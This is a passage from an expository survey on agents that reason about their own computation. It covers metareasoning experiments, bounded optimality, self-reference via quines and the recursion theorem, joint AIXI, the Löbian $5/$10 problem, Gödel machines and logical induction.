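In the first two rows, the method beat the simpler rules even when the experimenters had chosen the best settings for those rules. The version that assumes the bounds fall independently did less well, probably because the bounds for different actions tend to fall together. In the third row, the penalty for thinking or acting in the starting cell was 100, about ten times the penalty elsewhere. The agent thought there once, because it needed a first measurement of how the bounds change, and then moved away before planning further. The rule that plans only at the start did very badly.

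The fourth test exposed the method's main weakness. Winds almost everywhere pushed the agent away from the goal while it was thinking, so planning for one to three rounds at the start and then moving was close to optimal. With the new method, the agent did well on many trips, but it sometimes thought for too long and drifted into a cell it had never visited. It had no bounds recorded for that cell, so it had to think again, and the wind carried it into another unfamiliar cell. In the last test, an extra wind along the top edge of the grid let the agent recover from such mistakes.

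Lin and colleagues tried to remedy the myopic assumption by looking several rounds ahead, but this performed poorly because each prediction rested on earlier ones and the errors accumulated. More metareasoning made the decisions worse, even though the experiment did not penalize the agent for the extra time spent on it.

### Who pays for the thinking?

If the top level uses little computation, the agent doesn't have to think about its own thinking while it is trying to act. In most proposals, someone else has done much of that thinking beforehand.

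#### Measuring how a planner improves

Horvitz and Breese's full problem also covers methods that speed up a solution, such as looking for a better way to formulate it. Suppose a planner wants an answer with a fraction f of the full value, and each second of preparation raises its rate of progress from k<sub>0</sub> by a further amount l. The total time is

$$t=t_m+\frac{-\ln(1-f)}{k_0+l\,t_m}+t_{mm}$$

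With f = 0.9 and k<sub>0</sub> = 0.1, a planner that starts work at once needs 23 seconds. If l is 0.05, it does best to prepare for 4.8 seconds and then work for 6.8 seconds, which takes 11.6 seconds plus t<sub>mm</sub> in total. If k<sub>0</sub> is 0.4 instead, the problem takes 5.8 seconds without preparation, and any preparation would lengthen the total.

The planner can do this calculation quickly because Horvitz and Breese solved the equations in advance. It also needs values for k<sub>0</sub> and l, which someone has to obtain by studying similar problems. This moves work from the planner to the researchers. If a new problem is unlike the ones they studied, the planner may divide its time badly without any sign that something is wrong.

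#### Choosing the program instead of the computation

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, move the whole decision to the designer. They argue that the best choice of computations is often harder to find than the best action, so an agent that had to find it would be no better off. Their alternative is bounded optimality. For a machine M and a set of environments **E**, each with a probability, the bounded-optimal program is

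$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal L_M}V(l,M,\mathbf E)$$

where 𝓛<sub>M</sub> contains every program that the machine can run, and V is the expected value of the results when M runs program l. The environment keeps changing while the program runs, so V already includes the cost of slow thinking. A chess program that finds a perfect move after its time has run out loses the game.

This definition can always be satisfied, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them must be the best. That program need not reason about its own thinking or even contain a description of its goals. Unlike AIXItl's choice between candidates, the comparison between programs happens only once, before the agent starts.

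Finding the best program is still difficult. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2<sup>26</sup> different programs. Russell and Subramanian solved the much simpler case of a machine that sorts letters by postcode, and did not try to find the best program for chess. The machine has several neural networks that read addresses, and the slower ones are more accurate. It must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives, and it can't predict when that will be.

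If the deadline for each letter were known exactly, or if each second of computation reduced utility by a fixed amount, a single network would be the best program. When letters arrive at random times, the machine can do better by running a fast network first, then slower ones, and using the best answer it has when the next letter arrives. In a simulation with around six letters arriving per minute, the best sequence was about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware.

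For n networks with a total running time of L, finding the best sequence takes on the order of n²L steps. The simulation used 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40, so this is about 1.3 million steps. The designer does this search once, and the machine then needs no computation to choose what to run for each letter. The result depends on the designer knowing how accurate the networks are and how often letters arrive. For an agent with a wider range of tasks, the search is far larger, and the designer may not know what problems the agent will meet.

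#### A faster machine

The designer can avoid part of this problem by using a faster computer. Russell and Subramanian describe a universal program that runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best one for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. Suppose a rival designed for a particular task gives its answer after 5 seconds. The universal program matches it by the end of its 8-second stage, after 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds. On a machine four times as fast, that takes less than 4 seconds, and the same speedup is enough for any deadline.

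The faster hardware therefore makes up for the universal program not knowing how long it has, but the program still can't always decide when to stop. If there is a deadline, a signal that time is up solves the problem. If each second of delay instead makes the answer less valuable, the right time to stop depends on how quickly that value falls, so someone has to supply a target quality at which the program should stop.

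#### Learning the rules

A designer who doesn't know the accuracy of each network can estimate it from examples. Russell and Subramanian prove a bound on the loss from such estimates. If each learned network is within 0.01 of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of its quality is within 0.005 of the truth, the resulting program's value is at most 0.02 below the best possible. The bound holds with high probability for problems drawn from the same source as the examples. The computation done in training then lets the agent think less when it runs, as it does for language models that learn to write shorter chains of reasoning.

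In this proof, the learning algorithm is not part of the agent. It finishes before the agent starts and has no deadline. An agent that learns while it acts must also decide how much time to spend on learning. Russell and Subramanian point out that a small program of this kind may never settle into a stable best form, and would instead have to "rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete". The designer could then no longer make every choice in advance, and the agent would have to make some of them, as in the Gödel machine, a program designed to rewrite itself when it can prove that the change is worthwhile.

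## Can a planner run a complete model of itself?

A program that rewrites itself needs a copy of its own code to examine. It can get one easily, but a planner runs into trouble if it tries to predict its own next action by running the copy to the end before it acts.

### A program can hold its own code

Even the copy may look impossible, because a program that contained its full text plus an instruction to print it would be longer than itself. The solution is to use one piece of text twice. Take this instruction:

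> Print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole instruction, including its quotation marks. Programmers call a program that prints its own code a quine, and every general-purpose programming language has quines.

In 1938 Stephen Kleene proved a more general result, the recursion theorem. Let Q be any computable procedure that takes a program and an input. Then there is a program p such that

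$$\varphi_p(y)=Q(p,y)\quad\text{for every input } y$$

where φ<sub>p</sub>(y) is what p does with the input y. Q might count the characters in the code it receives, or run that code for 1,000 steps. The theorem guarantees a program that does the same to itself. A planner can therefore have a complete self-model, in the sense of a complete description.

*Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) uses the theorem to prove that a universe can contain a computer that simulates the whole universe, including the computer itself. The proof assumes that the universe follows computable laws and can run any program. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that the simulated computer would also have to simulate the universe and itself, as would the computer inside that simulation, without end.

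The regress ends if each simulation runs more slowly than the thing it simulates. Suppose every simulated step takes ten real ones. A program then needs 10,000 steps to simulate its own first 1,000. In those 1,000 steps, the simulated copy gets through 100 steps of its own simulation. The copy inside that one gets through 10, and the next gets through 1. Wolpert requires only that the computer eventually works out the state of the universe at a chosen moment, and treats the time this takes as a separate question. The answer may therefore come after that moment, but a planner needs it before it acts.

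### Running the copy takes too long

Suppose a planner takes T steps to choose an action, and that it begins by simulating this entire run, step by step. Each simulated step takes at least one real step, and the planner needs at least one more to use the result. So

$$T\ge T+1$$

which no finite number satisfies. A planner built this way would never act. Faster hardware doesn't help, because T counts steps and not seconds. A second, faster computer could simulate the planner and finish first, but only because its own steps are not part of the run it simulates.

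The argument applies only to a complete simulation. A planner can still simulate the beginning of its run, and it may be able to predict the result without simulating any of it. For example, if a program's last line makes it go left whatever its search has found, you can predict that it will go left without running the search.

### The model takes up too much room

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write that "an agent can't fit inside its own head" in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their environment. A program can store its own code, as a quine does, but a running program also has working memory. If a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory tracked an exact copy of itself, the copy's memory would fill all 8 gigabytes and leave no room for the tracking program, unless the contents happened to compress well.

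Soares describes a related problem for a predictor that uses Solomonoff's method but considers only programs that are shorter than l bits and take at most t steps per turn. The predictor has to run all of these programs, so it takes more than t steps per turn. Any world that computes the predictor must also take more than t steps, so the predictor has excluded all such worlds and would "assign zero probability to its own existence".

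Raising the time limit t doesn't solve the problem. With l = 100 there are about 10<sup>30</sup> programs, so the predictor may need about 10<sup>30</sup> × t steps per turn. If t is raised to that number, the predictor's own running time grows by the same factor and still exceeds the limit.

Such a predictor may still make good predictions, because a much simpler program can often produce the same percepts as the real world. But its predictions are no longer guaranteed to converge to the truth, since Solomonoff's proof assumes that the true environment is among the hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant point out that its beliefs may then oscillate for ever. For example, a predictor might watch tosses of a fair coin while considering only two hypotheses, equally likely at first: that heads comes up ⅓ of the time or ⅔ of the time. Every head doubles the odds in favour of ⅔, and every tail halves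 them. The predictor assigns over 99 per cent probability to ⅔ whenever heads are seven ahead, and the same probability to ⅓ whenever tails are seven ahead. Both will happen again and again. The predictor's total error is still guaranteed never to be much worse than that of the best hypothesis it considers.

Soares concludes that an agent inside the world has to reason about environments that it cannot compute.

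### The agent can do the opposite

Even a predictor with unlimited time and memory can fail if the agent sees the prediction before acting. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and a predictor announces which way the agent will go. The agent can respond in four ways.

| If told "left" | If told "right" | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| goes left | goes left | "left" |
| goes right | goes right | "right" |
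| goes left | goes right | either |
| goes right | goes left | none |

The argument in the last row is called a diagonal argument. It applies to any predictor, including an agent predicting itself. Suppose a planner contains a subroutine meant to predict what any program will do. By the recursion theorem, the planner can pass its own code to the subroutine, wait for the answer and do the opposite. The subroutine must then either be wrong or never finish. The proof that AIXI is not computable uses the same idea.

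An agent may have good reasons to defy a prediction. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who learns that the opponent expects rock should play something else. But the argument rules out only a prediction that the agent sees and then defies. A secret prediction can be right, and so can a public one if the agent responds as in any of the first three rows. Demski and Garrabrant note that in the third row, the predictor can control the agent by choosing which prediction to announce.

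A prediction can also be a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) recounts an old debate about whether public predictions defeat themselves. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, showed that a correct public prediction can exist. They used Brouwer's theorem, which implies that a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. For example, if an agent is told that it will go left with probability p, and then goes left with probability 1 − p, the prediction p = ½ is correct.

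This doesn't work if the agent's response jumps. Suppose it goes left whenever p is below ½ and right otherwise. Then no p is correct, because any p below ½ should have been 1 and any other p should have been 0. A planner that always takes the highest-value action is prone to such jumps, because a tiny change in a prediction can change which action that is. Reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the same device, avoid the contradiction by answering at random at the point of the jump.

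### AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

AIXI has unlimited time and memory, so it doesn't face the limits on speed and size. But *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes AIXI as "too smart for AIXI to be able to understand it". AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI.

Ordinary AIXI gets by without understanding itself because its actions enter every hypothesis as inputs. The most direct way to make it part of its world is to let the hypotheses predict the actions too. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that print the whole history, with actions and percepts in turn, and it has a universal prior ξ over such histories. After the history x, it predicts that action a will lead to percept e with probability

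$$\xi(e\mid x\,a)=\frac{\xi(x\,a\,e)}{\xi(x\,a)}$$

It then plans ahead as AIXI does, using these probabilities.

This turns the agent's own actions into evidence. Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors, and joint AIXI gives equal weight to two hypotheses. In the first, the prize is on the left and the agent opens the left door with probability 0.8. The second is the same with left and right swapped. If the agent considers opening the left door, the first hypothesis gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, so the left door seems worth 0.8. By the same calculation, so does the right door. Ordinary AIXI would value each at 0.5. Joint AIXI's answer is sensible if whoever hid the prize could predict the agent's choice, and wishful thinking if not. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a form of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence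 for, not only by what it would cause.

### Failing to learn that the world copies you

Wyeth and Hutter tested the idea on what they call the simplest possible environment. The agent's action is a 0 or a 1, and the environment returns the same bit as the reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes. If the rule's program has a weight of 1/1,024, AIXI's prior gives the true sequence of rewards, of any length, a total probability of at least 1/1,024. Each time AIXI gives the correct reward a probability of ½ or less, the total at least halves, so this can happen at most ten times.

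Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct reward never converges to 1. Wyeth and Hutter took this result from Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), who studied it in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* as a problem about sequences in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it.

The failure arises because the prior's probabilities for the next bit being 0 and being 1 add up to less than 1. Some programs stop printing partway through a history, and the remaining probability is the chance that the sequence ends.

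Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence that makes this loss as large as possible. They choose a number n and start with an empty string. As a computer refines its estimates of the prior, they watch the probabilities of the string's two possible continuations. Whenever the estimate for one of them rises above 2<sup>−n</sup>, they add the other bit to the string instead. Each addition gives up at least 2<sup>−n</sup> of probability, so the process must end after at most 2<sup>n</sup> additions. At that point, neither continuation has a probability above 2<sup>−n</sup>. But the string itself is fairly probable, because n is all you need to reconstruct it. Up to a constant factor, its probability is at least 2<sup>−K(n)</sup>, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n. The chance that the sequence continues is therefore at most about

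$$\frac{2\cdot 2^{-n}}{2^{-K(n)}}=2^{\,1-n+K(n)}$$

K(n) grows much more slowly than n, so this chance approaches 0 as n increases. Joining such strings together for larger and larger n gives a sequence that repeatedly reaches points where the predictor assigns a high probability to it ending. Writing every bit twice turns this sequence into a history in which each reward copies the action before it. This makes the loss smaller, but it still exceeds some fixed amount infinitely often.

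The failure is milder than it sounds. Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability of the correct bit always stays above some positive constant, and that the predictor can still be used to guess which bit comes next. It errs because it keeps assigning too much probability to the sequence ending.

#### What normalisation repairs

Normalisation fixes this by dividing the probabilities of 0 and 1 by their sum, so that they add up to 1. If the correct bit has a probability of 0.30 and the wrong one 0.01, with the other 0.69 lost, the normalised probabilities are about 0.97 and 0.03. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised predictor eventually learns any computable rule that fixes some of the bits exactly, even if the other bits follow no pattern. This surprised them, because other results about Solomonoff's method had not depended on normalisation.

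The proof is about programs that break the rule. Because the rule is computable, you can detect the first wrong bit in a program's output and stop the program there, so each of these programs behaves like one that prints a finite string and halts. Along any infinite sequence, the programs that print exactly the bits so far and then halt make up a vanishing share of the weight of all programs whose output begins with those bits. Flipping a string's last bit barely changes the length of its shortest program, so the weight of the programs that print the wrong bit also becomes negligible.

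Wyeth and Hutter conclude that joint AIXI with a normalised prior learns to predict every deterministic environment that its hypotheses cover, if the interaction never ends. This holds for any sequence of actions, so the agent can learn how the world responds without learning to predict itself.

#### What remains open

The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions. The adversary's sequence must be uncomputable, because otherwise the whole history would be computable and Solomonoff's theorem would guarantee convergence. That guarantee doesn't cover Joint AIXI's actions, but nobody has shown that Joint AIXI would choose a sequence that prevents convergence. In practice it may learn the copying rule easily. Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as adversarial because the process that produces them is outside the agent's hypotheses, which makes it hard to prove anything more favourable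 about them.

The positive result covers only environments without randomness, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to random ones. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves such an extension for a predictor with a reflective oracle, but the proof does not cover the ordinary predictor. Lattimore and colleagues also left open how fast the normalised predictor learns, which matters for an agent that loses rewards while it learns. Wyeth and Hutter think these difficulties justify Hutter's original decision to treat actions as inputs.

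### Taking five dollars instead of ten

A joint model also gives a probability for the agent's own next action, which raises the question of whether a planner should have one at all. The usual way to evaluate an action A is to ask how probable each result B is, given A:

$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(A)}$$

If the agent is certain that it will not do A, the numerator and denominator are both 0, and the formula is undefined. The universal prior never assigns a finite history a probability of exactly 0, so joint AIXI avoids dividing by 0, but P(A) can still become extremely small.

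An agent that reasons by logical proof can go wrong even in a trivial problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays it the value of the bill it takes. The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds one in which x is greater than y, and takes the $10 if it finds none in the time available.

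This agent takes the $5 if it searches for long enough. This follows from Löb's theorem. If a system of logic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. To apply the theorem here, let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent will find it, see that 5 is greater than 0, and take the 5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
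3. It doesn't take the 10. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent's system of logic can prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

The agent has made no logical error. It takes the $5 because it can prove that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and it can prove this only because it takes the $5. More time to search for proofs leads the agent to a worse choice, since in a shorter search it would have missed this proof and taken the $10.

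The agent in this example takes the $5 as soon as it finds a suitable proof and takes the $10 only by default. Demski and Garrabrant accept that this biases the example, so they also consider an agent that takes whichever action is supported by the first proof it finds. If this agent checks short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the straightforward proof for doing so is very short. But if the world runs a more complicated program with exactly the same payoffs, that proof gets longer while the misleading proof for taking the $5 hardly does, so the agent can again end up taking the $5.

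#### Doubt and experiments

Making the agent slightly unsure of what it will do makes P(A) positive, but it doesn't make the agent's predictions reasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and knows that a cosmic ray could damage its circuits and send it right. Suppose going left is worth 1, a deliberate right turn would be worth 5, and a right turn with damaged circuits would be worth −10. If nine in ten of its rare right turns involve damage, the agent calculates the value of going right as 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.5. It therefore goes left and never finds out that a deliberate right turn would have been better.

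Another remedy is to make the agent take a random action now and then, without letting it know when. The agent then learns from experience what each action leads to. But an action may have different effects as an experiment than as a habit. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer may not foresee a single random theft, or may not think it worth punishing, so the experiment makes stealing look profitable, even though the interviewer would not hire an agent whose code made it steal regularly.

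People who read about the $5 and $10 bills see the answer at once because they look at the problem from outside, where they can vary the agent's action while the rest of the world stays the same. AIXI does this too, so it never has to work out what would follow from an action it can prove it won't take. An embedded agent needs another way to separate its choice from the rest of the world.

### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

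Some philosophers hold that rational decision-makers must refuse to predict their own choices. Wolfgang Spohn argued in the 1970s that a decision theory should not assign probabilities to the actions under consideration. Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

One of their arguments starts from the idea that a probability is a betting rate. If you think there is a 30 per cent chance of rain, you should be willing to pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Now suppose you are choosing between tea and coffee, tea is worth 20 cents more to you, and someone offers you a ticket that pays $1 if you choose coffee. You should buy it at any price below 80 cents and then drink coffee. That 80-cent limit depends on how much you prefer tea, not on how likely you thought you were to choose coffee.

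They also argued that such probabilities are useless. To choose between tea and coffee, you compare what each would be worth to you, and the chance that you will choose tea doesn't affect that comparison. Levi added that if you were certain of choosing rationally and knew your own preferences, you could rule out every option except the best ones before you began, leaving nothing to deliberate about. The agent with the two bills has a similar problem, except that it rules out the better option.

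Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2002 that these arguments don't show that deliberation excludes self-prediction. The offer of a ticket changes the choice, so the price you would pay is a poor measure of what you believed before the offer. That doesn't mean you believed nothing. James Joyce made a similar objection to Levi in the same year. Joyce agreed that beliefs about your own actions don't help justify a choice, but argued that they are part of how a decision leads to action. On this view, such beliefs tend to make themselves true, which is why they can seem paradoxical. Alan Hájek went further in a 2016 paper, *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, and argued that you can rationally assign probabilities to your options while choosing between them.

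A planner that assigns no probability to its own choice also can't assign an overall probability to anything that depends on that choice. If you have no probability for going to a party, for example, you can't have an overall probability for seeing a friend there. A planner usually needs some of these probabilities.

Spohn and Levi's point about uselessness is strongest for a single choice that nothing else depends on or resembles, and weaker when the world contains copies of the agent. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, argue that an agent that predicts its own actions along with the rest of the world can recognise that its copy will choose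 as it does, and so has a reason to cooperate. An agent that treats its action as a free input takes the copy's choice as fixed and defects. Decision theorists disagree about which agent chooses rationally.

An agent's predictions of its own later choices can matter even when it is alone. Wyeth shows this with an example suggested by a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent that swims very well wants to get from one island to another. After jumping into the water, it can swim across or let itself sink. The best plan is to jump and then swim. AIXI would find this plan because its formula assumes that the agent will also pick the best action in the next cycle.

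An agent that predicts its next action instead of planning it may never jump. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 10, staying is worth 0 and drowning is worth −1,000. If the agent is 98 per cent sure that it would swim, jumping is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2, so it stays. It would have to be more than 99 per cent sure before jumping seemed worthwhile, and while it stays on land, it gets no evidence of what it would do in the water. Wyeth tried to prove that such an agent would come close to the best policy if it trusted itself enough, but has since marked the proof as broken because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. A designer could avoid the problem by making the agent plan all its later actions, as AIXI does. But the agent then couldn't allow for the possibility that something interferes with its hardware and makes it do something it hadn't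 planned.

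## Can a planner reason about its own computation without running it?

A planner can often learn something about a computation without running it, even though it can't simulate its whole run before it acts. For example, you know that the sum of two even numbers will be even before you add them. The Gödel machine applies this idea by acting on what it can prove about its own future. Logical induction, a later proposal, assigns probabilities to the results of unfinished computations.

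### A program with axioms about itself

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that divides its time between two programs. One acts in the environment and can use any existing method, even AIXItl. The other searches for proofs that a change to the machine's software would be worthwhile. The machine may change any of this software, including the proof searcher.

AIXI's cycles have no duration, but a Gödel machine lives through time steps 1, 2, 3 and so on up to T, and each basic operation takes one step. At any moment, its goal is to maximise

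$$u(s,\text{Env})=\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau=\text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\;s,\text{Env}\Big]$$

where r(τ) is the reward in step τ, s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of the environment, and μ describes how the environment behaves. Thinking uses up steps, so u already includes the rewards that the machine misses while it thinks.

The machine starts with a set of axioms, written in a formal logic, about:

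- the hardware, for example that the number marking the current instruction goes up by 1 at each step unless the program jumps elsewhere;
- the cost of each operation and the reward for each kind of input;
- whatever the designer knows about the environment;
- the machine's initial memory, including the code of the proof searcher, which the machine can contain for the same reason that a quine can;
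- the goal u, along with the usual rules of arithmetic and probability.

From these axioms, the machine can prove statements about its state many steps ahead. Running a program is sometimes quicker than proving what it will do, so the machine can also read part of its memory and add the contents to a proof as a theorem with a time label. This only works if the contents stay the same during the reading, so the reading procedure first checks whether they might change and adds nothing if they might. For instance, it can't add the number marking the current instruction, which changes while the machine reads it, though the machine may still be able to deduce that number from its code.

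### Sharing time between possible proofs

The searcher tests short programs that write proofs. It gives each program w a probability P(w), which is lower for longer programs, and works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program with a probability of at least 2<sup>−i</sup> for up to 2<sup>i</sup> × P(w) steps.

Suppose a program with a probability of 1/1,024 needs 1,000 steps to write a useful proof. It gets one step in phase 10 and 1,024 steps in phase 20, when it succeeds. The 20 phases together take at most about 2.1 million steps, plus the time to clear the memory after each test. A program ten bits longer would have about a thousandth of the probability, so the search could take about a thousand times longer.

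### When to stop searching

The searcher looks for what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem, which concerns a particular new program and a particular time t<sub>1</sub>:

$$u[\text{switch to the new program at }t_1]\;>\;u[\text{don't switch at }t_1]$$

If the machine finds a proof before t<sub>1</sub>, it waits until t<sub>1</sub> and then hands control to the new program. Not switching means continuing to search, so the right-hand side includes the value of anything better the searcher might find later. A proof of the target theorem therefore also proves that the machine should stop looking for an alternative.

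For example, suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns a reward of 1 per step. The searcher has found a program that would earn 3 per step but would not search any further, so switching now is worth 3,000. If the machine keeps searching, it will find a program that earns 4 per step after another d steps. Waiting is then worth

$$d+4\,(1{,}000-d)=4{,}000-3d$$

which is 3,400 if d is 200, but only 2,500 if d is 500. To justify switching now, the machine has to prove that d is at least 334. It doesn't need to know d exactly.

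The new program could also keep the old searcher and earn 3 per step while the search continues at the same speed. Switching is then better than waiting, whatever the value of d, because both lead to the same better program at the same time.

In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. An agent that plans the best route in every detail will go hungry, so it should prove only that leaving now is better than staying, and work out the details later. In another example, a Gödel machine starts with AIXItl as its acting program, in a world where pressing a lever repeatedly earns the maximum reward. AIXItl alone would finish its enormous setup before doing anything. With suitable axioms, the Gödel machine could find a short proof that it should interrupt the setup and press the lever.

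The machine can also change how it divides its time between searching and acting, or delete the searcher if more thinking would not help. This avoids the regress of metareasoning because one proof covers a change and all later changes that follow from it. But the designer still chooses the first searcher and its share of the time.

### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber proves that if the machine's axioms are consistent, every change it makes in this way is globally optimal, meaning that starting the new program has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one. The proof is short because the target theorem already includes that comparison.

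The result is relative to the goal, the axioms, the hardware and the current searcher. In the example above, if the searcher is slow and d is 500, the program that earns 3 per step counts as globally optimal, even though a better one exists. The axioms also have to be true, because consistent axioms can still imply false statements about the machine or its world.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever change itself. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of these may be statements that a particular change is useful. The machine has to ignore such changes even with unlimited time. Schmidhuber replies that people could not prove these changes useful either. But people often act without proof, and a Gödel machine must keep searching for one even when it assigns a probability near 1 to a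 change being useful.

A proof may also exist but take too long to find. If the search uses most of the machine's lifetime, the machine has little time left to benefit from the result. It may not be able to prove in advance that the search will fail.

### Why the machine has trouble trusting its successor

Another difficulty comes from Löb's theorem, which led the agent in the previous section to take $5 instead of $10. The theorem is that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Its proof uses a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then P is true".

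1. Suppose S is provable. The system can then prove both S and the fact that S is provable, and together these imply P. So if S is provable, P is provable too.
2. By assumption, the system can prove that if P is provable, P is true. It can therefore prove that if S is provable, P is true.
3. That statement is S, so the system has proved S. It can check this proof, and P follows.

Suppose a Gödel machine considers a successor that uses the same axioms and will make further changes whenever it can prove that they are good. The machine doesn't know what those changes will be. To approve the successor based on its method, the machine would need to prove, for every possible change, that "if the axioms prove this change is good, then it is good". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that every change is good, including the harmful ones. So if the axioms are consistent and can identify a harmful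 change, the machine can't use them to justify this general trust in its own proofs.

The machine can still approve some successors. In the example with the old searcher, both choices lead to the same later program, so the machine doesn't need to know whether that program is good. A faster searcher is harder to justify. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the benefit of doubling the speed of part of the searcher. But if the benefit comes from making later changes sooner, the machine has to show that those changes will be good, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to proving that. The machine could give its successor weaker axioms whose reliability it can prove, but the successor would then have to choose still weaker axioms for its own successor.

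### Probabilities for unfinished computations

A planner that could assign probabilities to unproved statements would not have to wait for proof. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this for facts of logic and mathematics. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so probability theory requires you to be as sure of it as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who hasn't calculated the digit might reasonably give it a probability of 10 per cent. Doubt that thinking alone could remove is called logical uncertainty.

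Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10 per cent. On each "day", or stage of computation, a slow theorem prover adds to its list of proved statements and the market sets new prices. The traders are programs whose running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

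A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited gains while risking only limited losses. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5. By day 1,000, it has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000, and its profit keeps growing.

A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. If the theorem prover shows that at least one of two statements is true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, the trader can buy ten of each for $5. Those shares will pay at least $10.

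A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit. This is weaker than the traditional requirement that nobody can get you to accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. A bookmaker who knew a mathematical fact that you didn't could always get you to accept such bets, so only someone who knew all of mathematics could meet the traditional requirement.

#### Finding the prices

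Each day, the algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one large trader and limits how much each can lose. It then looks for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing. Prices depend on what traders buy, and traders look at the prices before buying, so the calculation is circular. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that such prices exist.

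On day n, the large trader can gain at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so its total gains are at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1. If any trader on the list could make unlimited profits at limited risk, the large trader could too. Since the large trader's gains are capped, no trader on the list can exploit the market.

### Predicting which programs will halt

Logical inductors can recognise a pattern long before the theorem prover confirms each case. Suppose you can quickly write down a sequence of programs, one for each day, that all eventually halt. As n grows, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to program n halting approaches 1, even if running that program would take 2<sup>n</sup> steps or far longer. If the probabilities stayed too low, a trader could keep buying underpriced shares and profit when the proofs arrived.

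A predictor that always answered "yes" would also be right about these programs. The inductor can distinguish them from other sequences:

| Programs in the sequence | Question on day n | Probability approaches |
|---|---|---|
| All halt | Will program n halt? | 1 |
| All run for ever, and the axioms can prove it | Will program n halt? | 0 |
| All run for ever, whether or not the axioms can prove it | Will program n halt within f(n) steps? | 0 |

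In the last row, f can be any computable function, however fast it grows. If the axioms can't prove that a particular program runs for ever, the inductor always assigns some probability to the program halting eventually, but comes to assign a low probability to it halting within any reasonable time.

This doesn't contradict Turing's proof that no program can decide every case of the halting problem. The theorems cover the inductor's long-run predictions about sequences of programs that all behave alike, and don't establish when it will be right about any particular program.

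### Beliefs about its own beliefs

A logical inductor can also estimate its own prices. Consider the statement "the price of this statement on day n will be below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders should buy; otherwise it is false and they should sell. This resembles the previous section's agent, whose behaviour jumps at ½, leaving no correct public prediction. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for a sequence of such statements, one for each day, the price approaches 50 cents, eventually coming so close that no trader can reliably tell which side it will fall on.

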